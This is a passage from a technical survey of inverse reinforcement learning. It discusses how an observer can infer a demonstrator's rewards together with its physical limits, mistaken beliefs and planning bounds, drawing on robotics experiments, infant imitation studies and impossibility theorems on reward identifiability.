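Their method assumes that if a demonstration has more of something than its clumsier versions, the person wanted more of it. That assumption is reasonable for coffee left in the cup, but not for everything that takes effort.

Suppose a person can easily lift a cup to any height up to 60 cm, doesn't care about the height, and always lifts it 30 cm out of habit. The robot generates versions with sparser inputs, in which the cup rises only 10 or 20 cm, so the demonstration has the highest lift in the assumed choice set. The robot starts out considering it equally likely that each 10 cm of height is worth +1, 0 or −1 to the person. With β = 1, five identical demonstrations make the robot 97% sure that the person wants the cup high. If the reward is proportional to height, the robot will then lift the cup as high as its arm can reach.

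A robot that assumed the full range, from 0 to 60 cm in steps of 10, would be 99.9% sure after the same five demonstrations that height doesn't matter. The original robot learned a wrong reward because it underestimated the person's ability. The propositions that seem to rule this out don't apply, because they assume that the person always picks a single best option, and a person who is indifferent to height has no single best height.

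Economists have studied when it is safe to infer preferences from part of a choice set. Guevara (2022), in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"*, points out that Crawford and colleagues had left out a necessary correction, which Daniel McFadden derived in 1978. If D is the smaller set and V is the value of an option, the corrected probability of choosing option *i* is

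P(i | D) = exp(Vᵢ + ln π(D | i)) / Σ exp(Vⱼ + ln π(D | j)), summing over every *j* in D

Here π(D | i) is the probability that the researcher would have ended up with the set D if the person had chosen *i*. The correction cancels only if this probability is the same for every option in D.

The cup example fails this test. If the person had lifted the cup only 10 cm, the robot would have generated even lower lifts, not the set of 10, 20 and 30 cm. Only the 30 cm demonstration could have produced that set, so π is zero for the other two options. The corrected probability of the demonstration is then 100% whatever the person wants, so the robot learns nothing. Everything the uncorrected method learned about height came from assuming that the lower lifts were the person's only alternatives.

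Small random deformations come closer to passing the test, because the same noise could often have turned either path into the other. They would also raise the cup about as often as they lowered it, so they would not exaggerate the habit. But the robot that used only noisy alternatives recovered less of what the students meant. The sparser and steadier alternatives help when the demonstrator's limit is real but cause trouble otherwise.

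The bias may be small in some applications. Crawford and colleagues accepted Guevara's point and changed how they construct their smaller sets, but their chocolate results stayed much the same. But their sets contain products that each shopper had bought, while the robot's contain versions generated to be clumsier than the demonstration.

Asking people what they meant could help, if the robot asks about the right things. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a person concentrates on keeping a cup upright and carries it past a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the distance is unimportant or the person just wasn't paying attention to it. It measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations, compares this with simulations in which that feature did or didn't matter, and asks for new demonstrations addressing the features that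 seem neglected. In simulation and with a real arm, the robot recovered rewards better with these targeted requests than with random ones.

This method would probably overlook the habit, because a person who always lifts a cup to 30 cm shows almost no variation in height. The robot would treat height as something the person controls carefully and would have no reason to ask. As a simple extra check, the robot could ask whenever the learned reward leads to behavior well outside anything the person showed. It would then ask whether higher is better before lifting the cup to 80 cm. It would also ask before carrying the coffee upright for the first time, but that question is easy to answer.

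## Inferring the demonstrator's limits together with its goals

An observer who sees a robot take a ramp may not know whether it could have climbed the stairs. A method with a fixed choice set has to guess. The alternative is to treat the robot's capability as a second unknown and estimate it along with the reward. If *r* is a candidate reward, *c* is a candidate capability and C_c is the choice set that goes with it, the probability of each pair after demonstrations ξ₁ to ξₙ is

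P(r, c | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(r) P(c) Π P(ξᵢ | r, C_c)

P(r) and P(c) are the observer's prior beliefs about the reward and the choice set. The last factor is the Boltzmann formula for a demonstrator with that reward and choice set, and ∝ means the results still need rescaling to add up to 1.

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) uses the same structure to infer an agent's goals and beliefs. Its program lists every combination of goal and starting state, gives each a weight, and multiplies the weight by the probability of each new action. This also works for rewards and capabilities if there are few candidates for each.

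### Four explanations for one trip

Suppose the observer starts with four equally likely cases. As before, the ramp takes seven steps and the stairs take three, disliking stairs adds a penalty of 8, and β = 1. The last column adds a second trip, in which the ramp is now 20 steps long and the demonstrator still uses it.

| Can it climb? | Does it dislike stairs? | Chance of taking the 7-step ramp | Probability after that trip | Probability after the 20-step trip too |
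|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 1.8% | 0.6% | Below 0.01% |
| Yes | Yes | 98.2% | 32.7% | Below 0.01% |
| No | No | 100% | 33.3% | 50% |
| No | Yes | 100% | 33.3% | 50% |

After the first trip, the probability that the demonstrator dislikes stairs is 66%, and the probability that it can't climb them is 67%. Either explanation could account for the trip, so learning about one changes the probability of the other. If the observer then learns that the demonstrator can climb stairs, the probability that it dislikes them rises to 98.2%, but if the observer learns that it can't, that probability falls back to 50%.

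Watching the same trip again adds little information, because a robot that can't climb and one that dislikes climbing would both take the seven-step ramp nearly every time. After ten such trips, the probability is 71% that the robot can't climb and 65% that it dislikes climbing.

The longer ramp distinguishes inability from dislike. Even a demonstrator that dislikes the stairs finds them only as bad as walking 11 steps, so one that could climb would almost certainly take them over a 20-step ramp. If it takes the ramp, the probability that it can't climb rises above 99.9%, and the probability that it dislikes climbing returns to about 50%. If it switches to the stairs, the observer learns that it can climb and, with 98% probability, that it dislikes doing so.

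The change has to be large enough, however. A robot that dislikes stairs would still prefer a nine-step ramp, so taking it would raise the probability of inability only to 70%. The result also depends on which rewards the observer considers. If they also included a stair penalty of 30, a demonstrator with that penalty would take the 20-step ramp too, and the probability of inability would reach only 75%. More generally, some limits and preferences produce identical behavior.

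### Learning what a partner can do

*Getting to Know One Another* applies joint inference to a robot that helps a person without knowing that person's goal or abilities. The paper defines capability as the probability that an action succeeds when the agent tries it. This separates the agent's skill from the physics of the world, so the robot can keep what it has learned about a person when the task changes.

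The robot estimates the person's capability by counting successes and failures. If it starts with the equivalent of one success and one failure, and then sees the person fail three times to pick up a bottle, its estimate is 1/5, or 20%. It also tracks what the person believes about the robot's abilities, and it earns a reward for making those beliefs accurate. The reward is the overlap between the believed and true probabilities, Σ min(p, q). If the robot succeeds 80% of the time but the person expects 50%, the overlap is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, while a correct belief would give 1.

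In the main experiment, people and a real Fetch robot filled a shopping list that only the person could see. The rules kept people from picking up bottles of cleaning fluid, and the robot could not pick up small sweets. Both could pick up yellow cups, but half of the cups had faults visible only under ultraviolet light, so people chose a good cup half the time and the robot 80% of the time. A robot that didn't account for the rule against people picking up bottles might infer that the bottles weren't on the list, because the person never took one.

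The study recruited 28 people and assigned half of them to a comparison robot that inferred the list but had no model of capability. Teams with the full system earned higher rewards on average over the last three of five rounds (p = 0.002). Participants also reported trusting it more (p = 0.037), but answers to the other three survey questions did not differ significantly.

The researchers excluded four participants who couldn't pick up the bottle at all but said the robot was worse at it than they were. This answer may show inattention, but it is also a belief about relative ability, which the study was meant to measure.

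People could also make a gesture meaning that they wanted an item but couldn't pick it up. The gesture reveals both the goal and the limit, so the experiment doesn't show how well the robot would have done by watching only ordinary choices. The comparison robot also lacked the reward for correcting people's beliefs, so the gain may have come partly from what people learned about the robot.

### When the demonstrator is wrong about the world

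A person may be physically able to do something but misjudge what their actions will do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, treat such a person as someone who acts almost optimally in an imaginary world. The probability of each action is proportional to exp Q(s, a), where

Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ], V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

The expectation uses the dynamics the person believes in, which may differ from the real ones. For example, someone who forgets about inertia will brake too late, although their timing would be right in a world without inertia.

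Reddy and colleagues do this in two stages. They first watch the person attempt tasks with known rewards and search for the beliefs about the dynamics that make the person's actions most probable. They then use those beliefs to work out what the person wants in new tasks.

The first stage needs several tasks. If someone always heads for the same corner, the observer can explain every action by supposing the person thinks every button leads there. In a simulated 7-by-7 grid, where any square could be the target, the inferred beliefs became more accurate as the number of targets rose. The simulated user's beliefs were also easier to infer when the user mixed up the buttons in the same way on every square than when the mix-up varied between squares.

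In another grid experiment, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed when the user had mixed up the buttons, but it recovered accurate rewards once it used the user's inferred beliefs. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than random but much worse than the two-stage method. Starting with tasks whose goals are known evidently makes the problem much easier.

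The inferred beliefs can also be used to help the user directly. When the user presses a button, the program infers the state the user expects next, then takes the real action that comes closest to producing it. Reddy and colleagues tested this with 12 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 45 rounds with help and 45 without, in varying order. Assistance significantly raised the success rate and lowered the crash rate (p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

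The inferred version of the game ran more slowly than the real one. Reddy and colleagues read this as a mistaken belief, because people played as if they underestimated gravity. They also allow that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because planning is hard. But slow reactions could produce the same pattern in players who understood the game. The assistance can work whether players misunderstand the game or react slowly, but an observer deciding whether to correct their beliefs or slow the game down needs to know which explanation is right.

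### Limited planning

Suppose a robot climbs the stairs whenever it can see them from its starting point, but takes the ramp when the stairs are around a corner. Its body and preferences are the same in both cases. The natural explanation is that it doesn't search far enough to find the hidden stairs.

The Boltzmann formula cannot represent this, because it depends only on how good each option is, not on how hard the option is to find. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, replace its random mistakes with a limit on planning. Their model gives each decision a budget *B*, such as the number of steps the agent looks ahead, and averages over the possible budgets:

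P(a | s) = Σ_B p(B) π(a | s; R, B)

The program then fits the reward R and the distribution of budgets together. Many planning methods work outward step by step, so the program doesn't have to plan separately for every budget. A search that looks 20 steps ahead produces the answers for 1 to 19 steps along the way, so planning for all 20 budgets takes about as long as planning for the largest one.

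Jacob and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents that preferred some exits of a maze to others and looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method recovered these planning depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors entirely to mistakes about the rewards. The method therefore inferred the agents' limits more reliably than their goals, even though their planning matched its assumptions exactly.

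The tests on people were less decisive. In one, a speaker described a color so that a listener could pick it out from three. The speaker's budget was the number of rounds of reasoning about how the listener would interpret the words. The fitted budgets were plausible, since the weakest players seemed to describe colors literally and stronger ones sometimes considered the alternatives. But the new model identified the intended color 84.0% of the time when it grouped players by skill, against 83.9% for the Boltzmann version, and did slightly worse when it grouped games by difficulty (82.7% against 83.5%).

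In chess, the fitted budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move. The model predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% for the best alternative that fitted a different search setting. All the players wanted to win, and the researchers trained the model to evaluate positions before fitting the budgets, so this experiment measures limits for a known goal. Only the maze experiment tests whether the method can separate an unknown goal from an unknown budget.

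### Comparing a plan with plans not taken

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) infers richer goals than a choice between exits. A vision-language model is given one to three demonstrations and proposes short Python programs that might describe the task, such as "put the utensils in the pot in order of size". A planner then generates other ways to carry out each proposed task and scores the proposal by whether the demonstrated way was a sensible choice among them. The vision-language model uses these scores to revise its proposals.

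A detour is evidence for a goal only if a direct route would have been better without that goal. If someone carries a mug to the sink before putting it on a shelf, the visit to the sink was probably part of the task. The method also favors a more specific explanation when the demonstration would be surprising without it. Few of the efficient ways to move a mug keep it upright throughout, so if the mug stays upright, this suggests that the task required it.

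In a simulated world of colored shapes, the method succeeded in 59% of new scenes after three demonstrations of spatial tasks, compared with 22% for the language model without the planner's scores. On a real arm, it inferred the correct program for three of four long tasks. Its plans achieved the goal in 57% of new scenes after three demonstrations, and removing the planner's scores cut this to 10%.

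The planner's abilities are fixed, however, so the method infers the demonstrator's goals but not its limits. If a demonstrator's gripper couldn't tilt, every mug would stay upright, and the robot would wrongly learn that mugs must be kept upright. This didn't matter much in the experiments, because people gave the demonstrations by controlling the robot's own arm. A natural extension would be to run the planner with several candidate bodies, generating a different set of alternatives for each, and to infer the body along with the program. That would multiply the computation, which is already heavy because the method must sample many ways of carrying out each plan.

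### Limits that show in someone else's movements

When two robots carry a beam together and one has a slow joint, the other may compensate by moving differently to keep the beam on course. An observer who watches only the damaged robot can then miss the problem.

In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) infer a robot's limits from its own movements and those of its healthy partner. A helper watches the two carry an object through open space. For each possible limit on a list, such as a joint that can't turn past some angle, it calculates how likely both robots' actions would be. The helper then takes the healthy robot's place and has to carry an object past obstacles with the impaired robot.

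In simulation with two fixed arms, using both robots' actions reduced the error in the inferred limits after one demonstration from 0.068 to 0.031. With arms on moving bases, it reduced the error after eight demonstrations from 0.042 to 0.009. In the simplest setting, carrying a rod in two dimensions, the advantage disappeared once the helper had seen four demonstrations, because the damaged robot's own movements then provided enough varied evidence to infer its limits.

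The table shows how often the helper succeeded on the new tasks with obstacles.

| What the helper knew about its partner | Rod | Fixed arms | Moving arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52% | 0% | 26% |
| Limits inferred by an earlier method | 56% | 44% | 37% |
| Limits inferred by Ye and colleagues' method | 93% | 85% | 63% |
| True limits | 96% | 89% | 70% |

A policy that cloned the demonstrations never succeeded, because the obstacles required movements the pair had not shown. Knowing the partner's limits was useful because the helper could apply that knowledge to a different task.

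The setting makes the limits easier to infer because the helper knows the goal, its list of possible limits includes the true one, and the simulated robots choose their actions according to the same model that the helper uses to interpret them. The experiments tested only three sets of limits in each setting. Knowing the goal matters most for joint inference, because an observer who didn't know where the pair wanted to take the beam would have to work out whether an odd path reflected the destination or the damaged joint.

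### Do infants take limits into account?

Developmental psychologists have asked whether people make such inferences from an early age. The best-known experiment uses a lamp that lights up when pressed. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) describes how György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király used it in 2002. Fourteen-month-olds watched a woman turn on the lamp by pressing it with her forehead. For one group, her hands were free. For the other, she pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands.

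A week later, 69% of the first group (9 of 13) pressed the lamp with their own heads, compared with 21% of the second (3 of 14). Gergely and colleagues concluded that the infants had considered why she used her head. If her hands were free, she had passed up an easier method, presumably because using her head had some advantage, whereas if they were busy, she had little choice. Deciding whether a robot took the ramp because it had wheels involves the same reasoning.

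The blanket changed more than what the woman could do with her hands, though. It was also a strange thing to look at. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected that it distracted the infants from the head touch, and they tested four versions:

| Demonstration | Infants who copied the head touch |
|---|---|
| Hands free | 10 of 14 |
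| Hands holding the blanket | 4 of 14 |
| Hands holding the blanket, which she had already worn while playing with the infant | 11 of 15 |
| Hands free, with red smiley faces on the table | 8 of 15 |

The third result is hard to explain with the original account. These infants had even more time to notice that the woman couldn't use her hands, but they copied her about as often as infants did when her hands were free. The smiley-face result is less informative because it did not differ significantly from either of the first two. Chance could also play a role in groups this small. Beisert and colleagues report p < 0.05 for the difference between the first two rows, but an exact test, which suits small samples better, gives about 0.06.

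A third explanation, proposed in 2011 by Markus Paulus and colleagues, including Bekkering from the original team, is posture. Infants usually put their hands on the table to steady themselves when they bend down, so the hands-free demonstration looks more like something they can do. In the 2011 study, infants often copied the head touch when the woman's hands rested on two balls on the table, and less often when she held her hands in the air. However, posture can't explain why infants copied the woman in the familiar blanket. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) also argue, in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, that the 2011 results have other explanations.

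Heimann and colleagues then tested 63 children, some in a laboratory and some at home or in day care. Between 42% and 50% copied the head touch after a delay, compared with about 5% who touched the lamp with their heads without a demonstration. Covering the woman's hands made no significant difference in either setting. The selective effect therefore failed to replicate, but the experimenters didn't pretend to be cold, so infants had less reason to see the blanket as a constraint. The laboratory study also had only ten children in the hands-visible group, too few to detect a moderate difference reliably.

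Heimann and colleagues describe two other results that suggest the cues matter. Twelve-month-olds copied selectively when the demonstrator's hands were tied to the table, but not when a blanket covered them. Another team found a much weaker effect when the adult neither spoke to nor looked at the infant. Infants may be able to take an obvious limit into account, but the head-touch studies don't establish that they do so by reasoning about what the adult could have done.

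### Failed attempts and pointless steps

Jacob and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Andrew Meltzoff as evidence that 18-month-olds can infer goals even from completely unsuccessful plans. The children saw adults try and fail to do something, then did what the adults had apparently meant to do instead of simply copying their movements. This finding is closer to what a learner needs than the head-touch effect is, because the demonstrations never showed the intended result.

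The strongest evidence for joint inference comes from older children. Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues propose that people reason with a "naive utility calculus", assuming that others weigh an action's rewards against its costs and that both can differ from person to person. If someone known to love cookies takes crackers from a low shelf instead of cookies from a high one, an observer can infer that the high shelf is hard for that person to reach. In the group's 2015 experiments, five- and six-year-olds inferred differences in competence from known preferences, and vice versa. They could also choose tests that would reveal what someone was able to do.

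Children do not always use this ability when they copy. In a 2005 experiment by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten, an adult performed some steps that had no effect on a puzzle box, then opened it. Three- and four-year-olds copied the useless steps even when the box was transparent and they could see that the steps did nothing. Young chimpanzees tended to skip those steps when the box was transparent. Psychologists call the children's behavior over-imitation.

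Over-imitation is evidence against the idea that people copy only what the goal requires, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that they infer a demonstrator's goals and limits together. A child may assume that an adult who could have skipped a step had some reason for including it, or may copy the adult to fit in. In either case, the copied step is weak evidence of how well the child understands the adult's limits. Over-imitation is also a reason not to treat human imitation as a model of efficient learning for robots.

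### Which observations to collect

A failed attempt can reveal a preference for something the demonstrator cannot have. Suppose a robot wrongly believes that it can climb, tries the three-step stairs and falls. With the same numbers as before, a robot that didn't mind stairs would try them 98.2% of the time, and one that disliked them would try them only 1.8% of the time. If robots that can climb rarely fall, the learner can infer from one attempt that the demonstrator probably can't climb and, with 98% probability, doesn't mind stairs. A robot that knew its limits would have taken the ramp whatever its preference, and the learner's estimate of that preference would have stayed at 50%. Removing failed attempts from a data set therefore discards some of the best evidence about goals.

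Direct questions can be better still, but the observer has to ask the right one. Suppose a legged learner shares the demonstrator's reward and has to pick a route after seeing the demonstrator take the seven-step ramp once. Given the 66% chance that the demonstrator dislikes stairs, the stairs have an expected penalty of 8.3, compared with 7 for the ramp, so the learner would take the ramp. If it first asks "Do you mind stairs?", there is a 34% chance that the answer is "no" and it can save four steps by taking the stairs, so the question saves about 1.4 steps on average.

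Asking "Can you climb stairs?" would not help the learner choose a route, because the ramp is at least as good whatever the answer. If the answer is yes, the demonstrator almost certainly dislikes stairs, and the learner should take the ramp. If it is no, the probability that the demonstrator dislikes stairs returns to 50%, and the two routes are equally good on average. Lengthening the ramp to 20 steps would not help this learner either, because it would lead to one of the same two conclusions.

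Learning the limit becomes useful when the observer has other reasons to think that most demonstrators don't mind stairs. If the initial probability that the demonstrator dislikes stairs were 25% instead of 50%, the question about ability would be worth 0.7 steps and the question about preference 1.6. A helper that has to work with the demonstrator, like the one carrying the beam, needs to know the limit regardless of what it reveals about the demonstrator's preferences.

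Demonstrators may not know their own limits, and with an old recording there is no one to ask. The next best evidence usually comes from recording the same demonstrator in varied situations, such as ramps of different lengths, several targets, or easier and harder searches. If someone was helping the demonstrator, the recording should include the helper too.

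## When behavior cannot tell a limit from a preference

A 20-step ramp could separate a robot that couldn't climb from one that disliked stairs, but only because the observer assumed the dislike was mild. If a legged demonstrator instead has a penalty of 100 for using the stairs, the three-step stairs are as bad for it as a 103-step ramp, so it takes any ramp clearly shorter than that. A wheeled demonstrator that doesn't mind stairs but can't climb them takes the same ramps. At β = 1, the legged robot chooses even a 90-step ramp more than 99.999% of the time, so no realistic number of recordings would distinguish the two.

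The two explanations have opposite implications for a legged learner choosing between the three-step stairs and a seven-step ramp. If the demonstrator had wheels and didn't mind stairs, the learner should climb and save 4 steps. If the demonstrator strongly disliked stairs, with the penalty of 100, climbing is worse for the learner than the ramp by the equivalent of 96 steps. The learner should therefore climb only if the probability of the strong dislike is below 4%, and watching more trips won't change that probability.

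A 120-step ramp would settle this case unless the penalty could be as high as 200. No matter how long the longest recorded ramp is, a large enough penalty explains every choice as well as an inability does.

An observer who knows that a demonstrator has wheels still can't tell from its behavior whether it would avoid stairs if it could climb them. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the reward for a state change with probability 0 can take any value without affecting behavior. The wheeled robot's reward for climbing stairs could be −100, 0 or +50, and a legged learner needs to know which because it can climb them.

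More recordings of the same kind don't help distinguish a limit from a preference. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for fixed dynamics, behavior determines a reward only up to potential shaping and changes on steps that the demonstrator never takes. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ is any function of the state, so a penalty for leaving a state cancels the bonus for entering it. Shaping doesn't change which policies are better, even for a different body, as long as the discount is the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the result for rewards that depend on states and actions. In that case, the added term averages Φ over the demonstrator's next states, so it can distort the reward for a learner whose actions lead elsewhere.

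### One behavior, many explanations

These results assume that the observer knows how the demonstrator plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward *R* and a planner *p*, which turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's biases, mistakes and mental limits. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = *p*(*R*), and has to work out both *p* and *R*.

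They start by proving that any reward can explain any behavior, using a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. The table applies this idea to a demonstrator that always takes the ramp, with the demonstrator's physical limits counted as part of the planner.

| Planner | Reward | What a legged learner would do with this reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best route but can't climb | −1 per step | Take the stairs |
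| Picks the best route and can climb | −1 per step, −100 for stairs | Take the ramp |
| Takes the ramp whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Anything |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the demonstrator would do, otherwise 0 | Take the ramp |
| Picks the worst route and can't climb | +1 per step | Wander forever without reaching the door |

The last row reverses both the planner and the reward in the first row. A planner that minimizes the negated reward behaves exactly like one that maximizes the original reward.

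Watching a perfectly rational demonstrator in enough different environments can remove much of the usual ambiguity about its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails when the demonstrator's planner is also unknown, because any reward can be paired with some planner that reproduces the demonstrator's behavior in every environment.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and reward. Adding one short instruction to a program for any pair that fits applies the planner to the reward and produces the policy. Another short instruction turns the policy into a planner that ignores its reward, or into a reward for following the policy. The shortest programs for these degenerate pairs therefore can't be much longer than the shortest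 program for any pair that fits.

Negating both parts of a pair also takes only a short instruction, and negating them again restores the original, so the true pair and its negation must have almost the same length. Either could be slightly shorter. If they differ by 10 bits, a standard simplicity prior favors the shorter one by about 1,000 to 1, but the theorem does not ensure that the shorter one is the true one.

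### What the theorem leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that human biases are intricate, that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to derive goals from behavior.

These are good reasons to think that the true pair is complicated, but human behavior is complicated too, and the true pair should be compared with the shortest program that produces the same behavior. If the brain contains something like goals and a planner, describing them might be the shortest way to describe what a person does. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the true one. The conjecture may still be right, but these arguments don't establish it. The problem of the negated reward remains whether or not the conjecture is right.

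Similarly, one could describe the universe with laws that do nothing and initial conditions that list every event, yet physicists still find useful laws. This suggests that inference isn't hopeless just because silly explanations exist. But physicists can test a law by its predictions, whereas a planner and its negation make the same predictions about the demonstrator in every situation.

The theorem also covers only evidence from behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and have calculated that her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his cards are better. She makes the same call in both cases, but examining her decision procedure could reveal which explanation is right, if the observer interprets its parts correctly.

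For a robot demonstrator, this kind of evidence is often easy to get. An engineer who sees that a robot has wheels learns something about its limits that no recording of its route could establish. The theorem is a bigger obstacle for human demonstrators, because nobody can inspect their planning in this way.

### Why unlimited data would not be enough

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a less formal version of the argument in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer had to find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano considered this problem wide open, even for a person making simple decisions in a toy world.

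His reason is that a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine imitate that person. To do better than the person, the machine must know which parts of the behavior are mistakes and leave them out. In his words, the error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". Models are usually trained to predict accurately, but this doesn't help separate goals from mistakes, because different ways of separating them can predict behavior equally well.

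Christiano accepts that goal inference works in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. Most robot tasks in this field are like this. Jonnavittula and Losey's robot could improve on its teachers when it learned to carry coffee upright because the researchers had told it which alternatives a clumsy joystick user could manage. Christiano's argument applies more strongly to tasks such as designing a city or running a company, where nobody has a simple description of people's mistakes.

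### Learning how the demonstrator plans

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a program could learn the error model from data. Their planner was a neural network that takes a map and a reward and produces a policy. Training adjusts the network until its policies match the demonstrator's. The program can then search for the reward that makes the trained planner reproduce new behavior.

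Because of the impossibility theorem, both methods relied on added assumptions, including that the demonstrator plans the same way on similar maps. One method used 7,000 examples with known rewards to learn a planner, a model of how the demonstrator plans, and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 other examples. The other method, which had no known rewards, first trained the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

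The demonstrators were simulated agents on 14-by-14 grids. One planned perfectly, one looked only a short way ahead, two overvalued immediate rewards, and two misjudged the risk of slipping. Each also had a noisy version that chose actions by the Boltzmann formula. The table shows how much of the maximum true reward an optimal planner would earn by using the inferred reward, averaged over each group of six.

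| How the program models the demonstrator | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal planning | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann-rational planning | 75% | 85% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 87% | 92% |
| Learned planner, starting near optimal | 87% | 86% |
| Learned planner, no starting assumption | 3% | 3% |
| Exact calculation that assumes near-optimal planning | 96% | 48% |

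Learning the planner was safer when the program had no information about whether the demonstrator was noisy. Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the inaccuracy of neural-network planners outweighs the benefit. The table supports this for demonstrators without noise, where the exact calculation did best even though it ignored their biases. But the learned planners did far better than this calculation for noisy demonstrators. An exact calculation that allowed for noise would have been a fairer comparison, but the experiment didn't include one.

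The planner with no starting assumption illustrates the theorem. On new maps, it predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 64% for the planner that started near optimal. Yet acting on the rewards it inferred for this demonstrator earned only 3% of the maximum, compared with 89% for the planner that started near optimal. As Christiano's argument would suggest, the model that predicted behavior better was much worse at identifying goals.

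All these demonstrators could move around the grid equally well, so the experiment tested limited planning and false beliefs rather than limited bodies. Each demonstrator also kept the same bias on every map. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people probably have different biases in different tasks.

### How a wrong model becomes a wrong reward

Even with the right kind of error model, an observer will get some details wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that in any task with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small difference between the demonstrator and the observer's model can lead the observer to infer a badly wrong reward. But the proof changes the demonstrator's behavior only at the exact actions in the recordings, which is unlikely to occur naturally.

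They also prove a more encouraging result. Let θ be the true reward parameters and θ̃ the inferred ones. Then

E‖θ̃ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D measures the difference between the demonstrator's policy and the observer's model of it, as an average Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downward as the reward parameters change, with a curvature of at least *c*. Under this condition, a more accurate model of the demonstrator gives a tighter bound on the reward error.

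The condition excludes the hardest version of the stairs problem. If a legged robot's penalty for stairs is between 0 and 8 and β = 1, its choice between the stairs and the seven-step ramp gives a *c* of about 0.018, so the factor 2/c is about 113, which is large but finite. A wheeled robot takes the ramp with probability 1 whatever the penalty, so the curve is flat, *c* is 0 and there is no bound. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data determine a unique reward, which sets aside the ambiguity between a limit and a preference.

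The bound for false beliefs about dynamics can also be loose. With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount of 0.9, it allows a divergence of up to 8 when the chance of slipping is misjudged by half a percentage point. A demonstrator could reach a divergence of 8 by always choosing an action to which the model assigns a probability of 0.03%.

The errors in their experiments changed much more gradually. In three simulated gridworlds, the reward error grew less than proportionally as the demonstrator increasingly underestimated the risk of slipping. They also recorded ten people playing a version of *Lunar Lander* in which the observer had to infer the location of the landing pad. Players often crashed before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers changed their model from near-perfect play toward how people actually played, the error in the inferred location fell steadily.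 This is good evidence that better models of the demonstrator help when the observer has only one number to infer and the behavior depends on it.

Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Their measure of the distance between two rewards is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. They prove that if the observer has the demonstrator's dynamics even slightly wrong, the standard models of behavior can't guarantee that the inferred reward is less than 0.5 from the true one.

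A version of their example shows how differences in dynamics can hide a preference. A demonstrator walks on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. It slips in the same way when it tries to go in other directions. Consider two possible rewards:

| Actual movement | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
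| Straight right | +1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | +1 | +2 |
| Straight left | −1 | +1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

Under either reward, trying to go right earns +1 on average, trying to go left earns −1, and trying to go up or down earns 0. The demonstrator therefore behaves the same way under both rewards, but a learner that never slips should go right under reward A and left under reward B.

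They prove a similar result for a wrong discount factor. But a wrong β does no harm by their measure because, with enough data, it changes the scale of the inferred reward without changing how that reward ranks policies.

The two papers ask different questions about wrong dynamics, so their results need not conflict. Hong and colleagues infer a small number of parameters and assume that the data determine them. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, including strange ones like reward B, and a single bad case is enough to rule out a guarantee. They also object that parameters can be close even when the preference is reversed, since a tiny reward for climbing is numerically close to a tiny penalty. They suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid their result, although the true reward must then be among those that remain.

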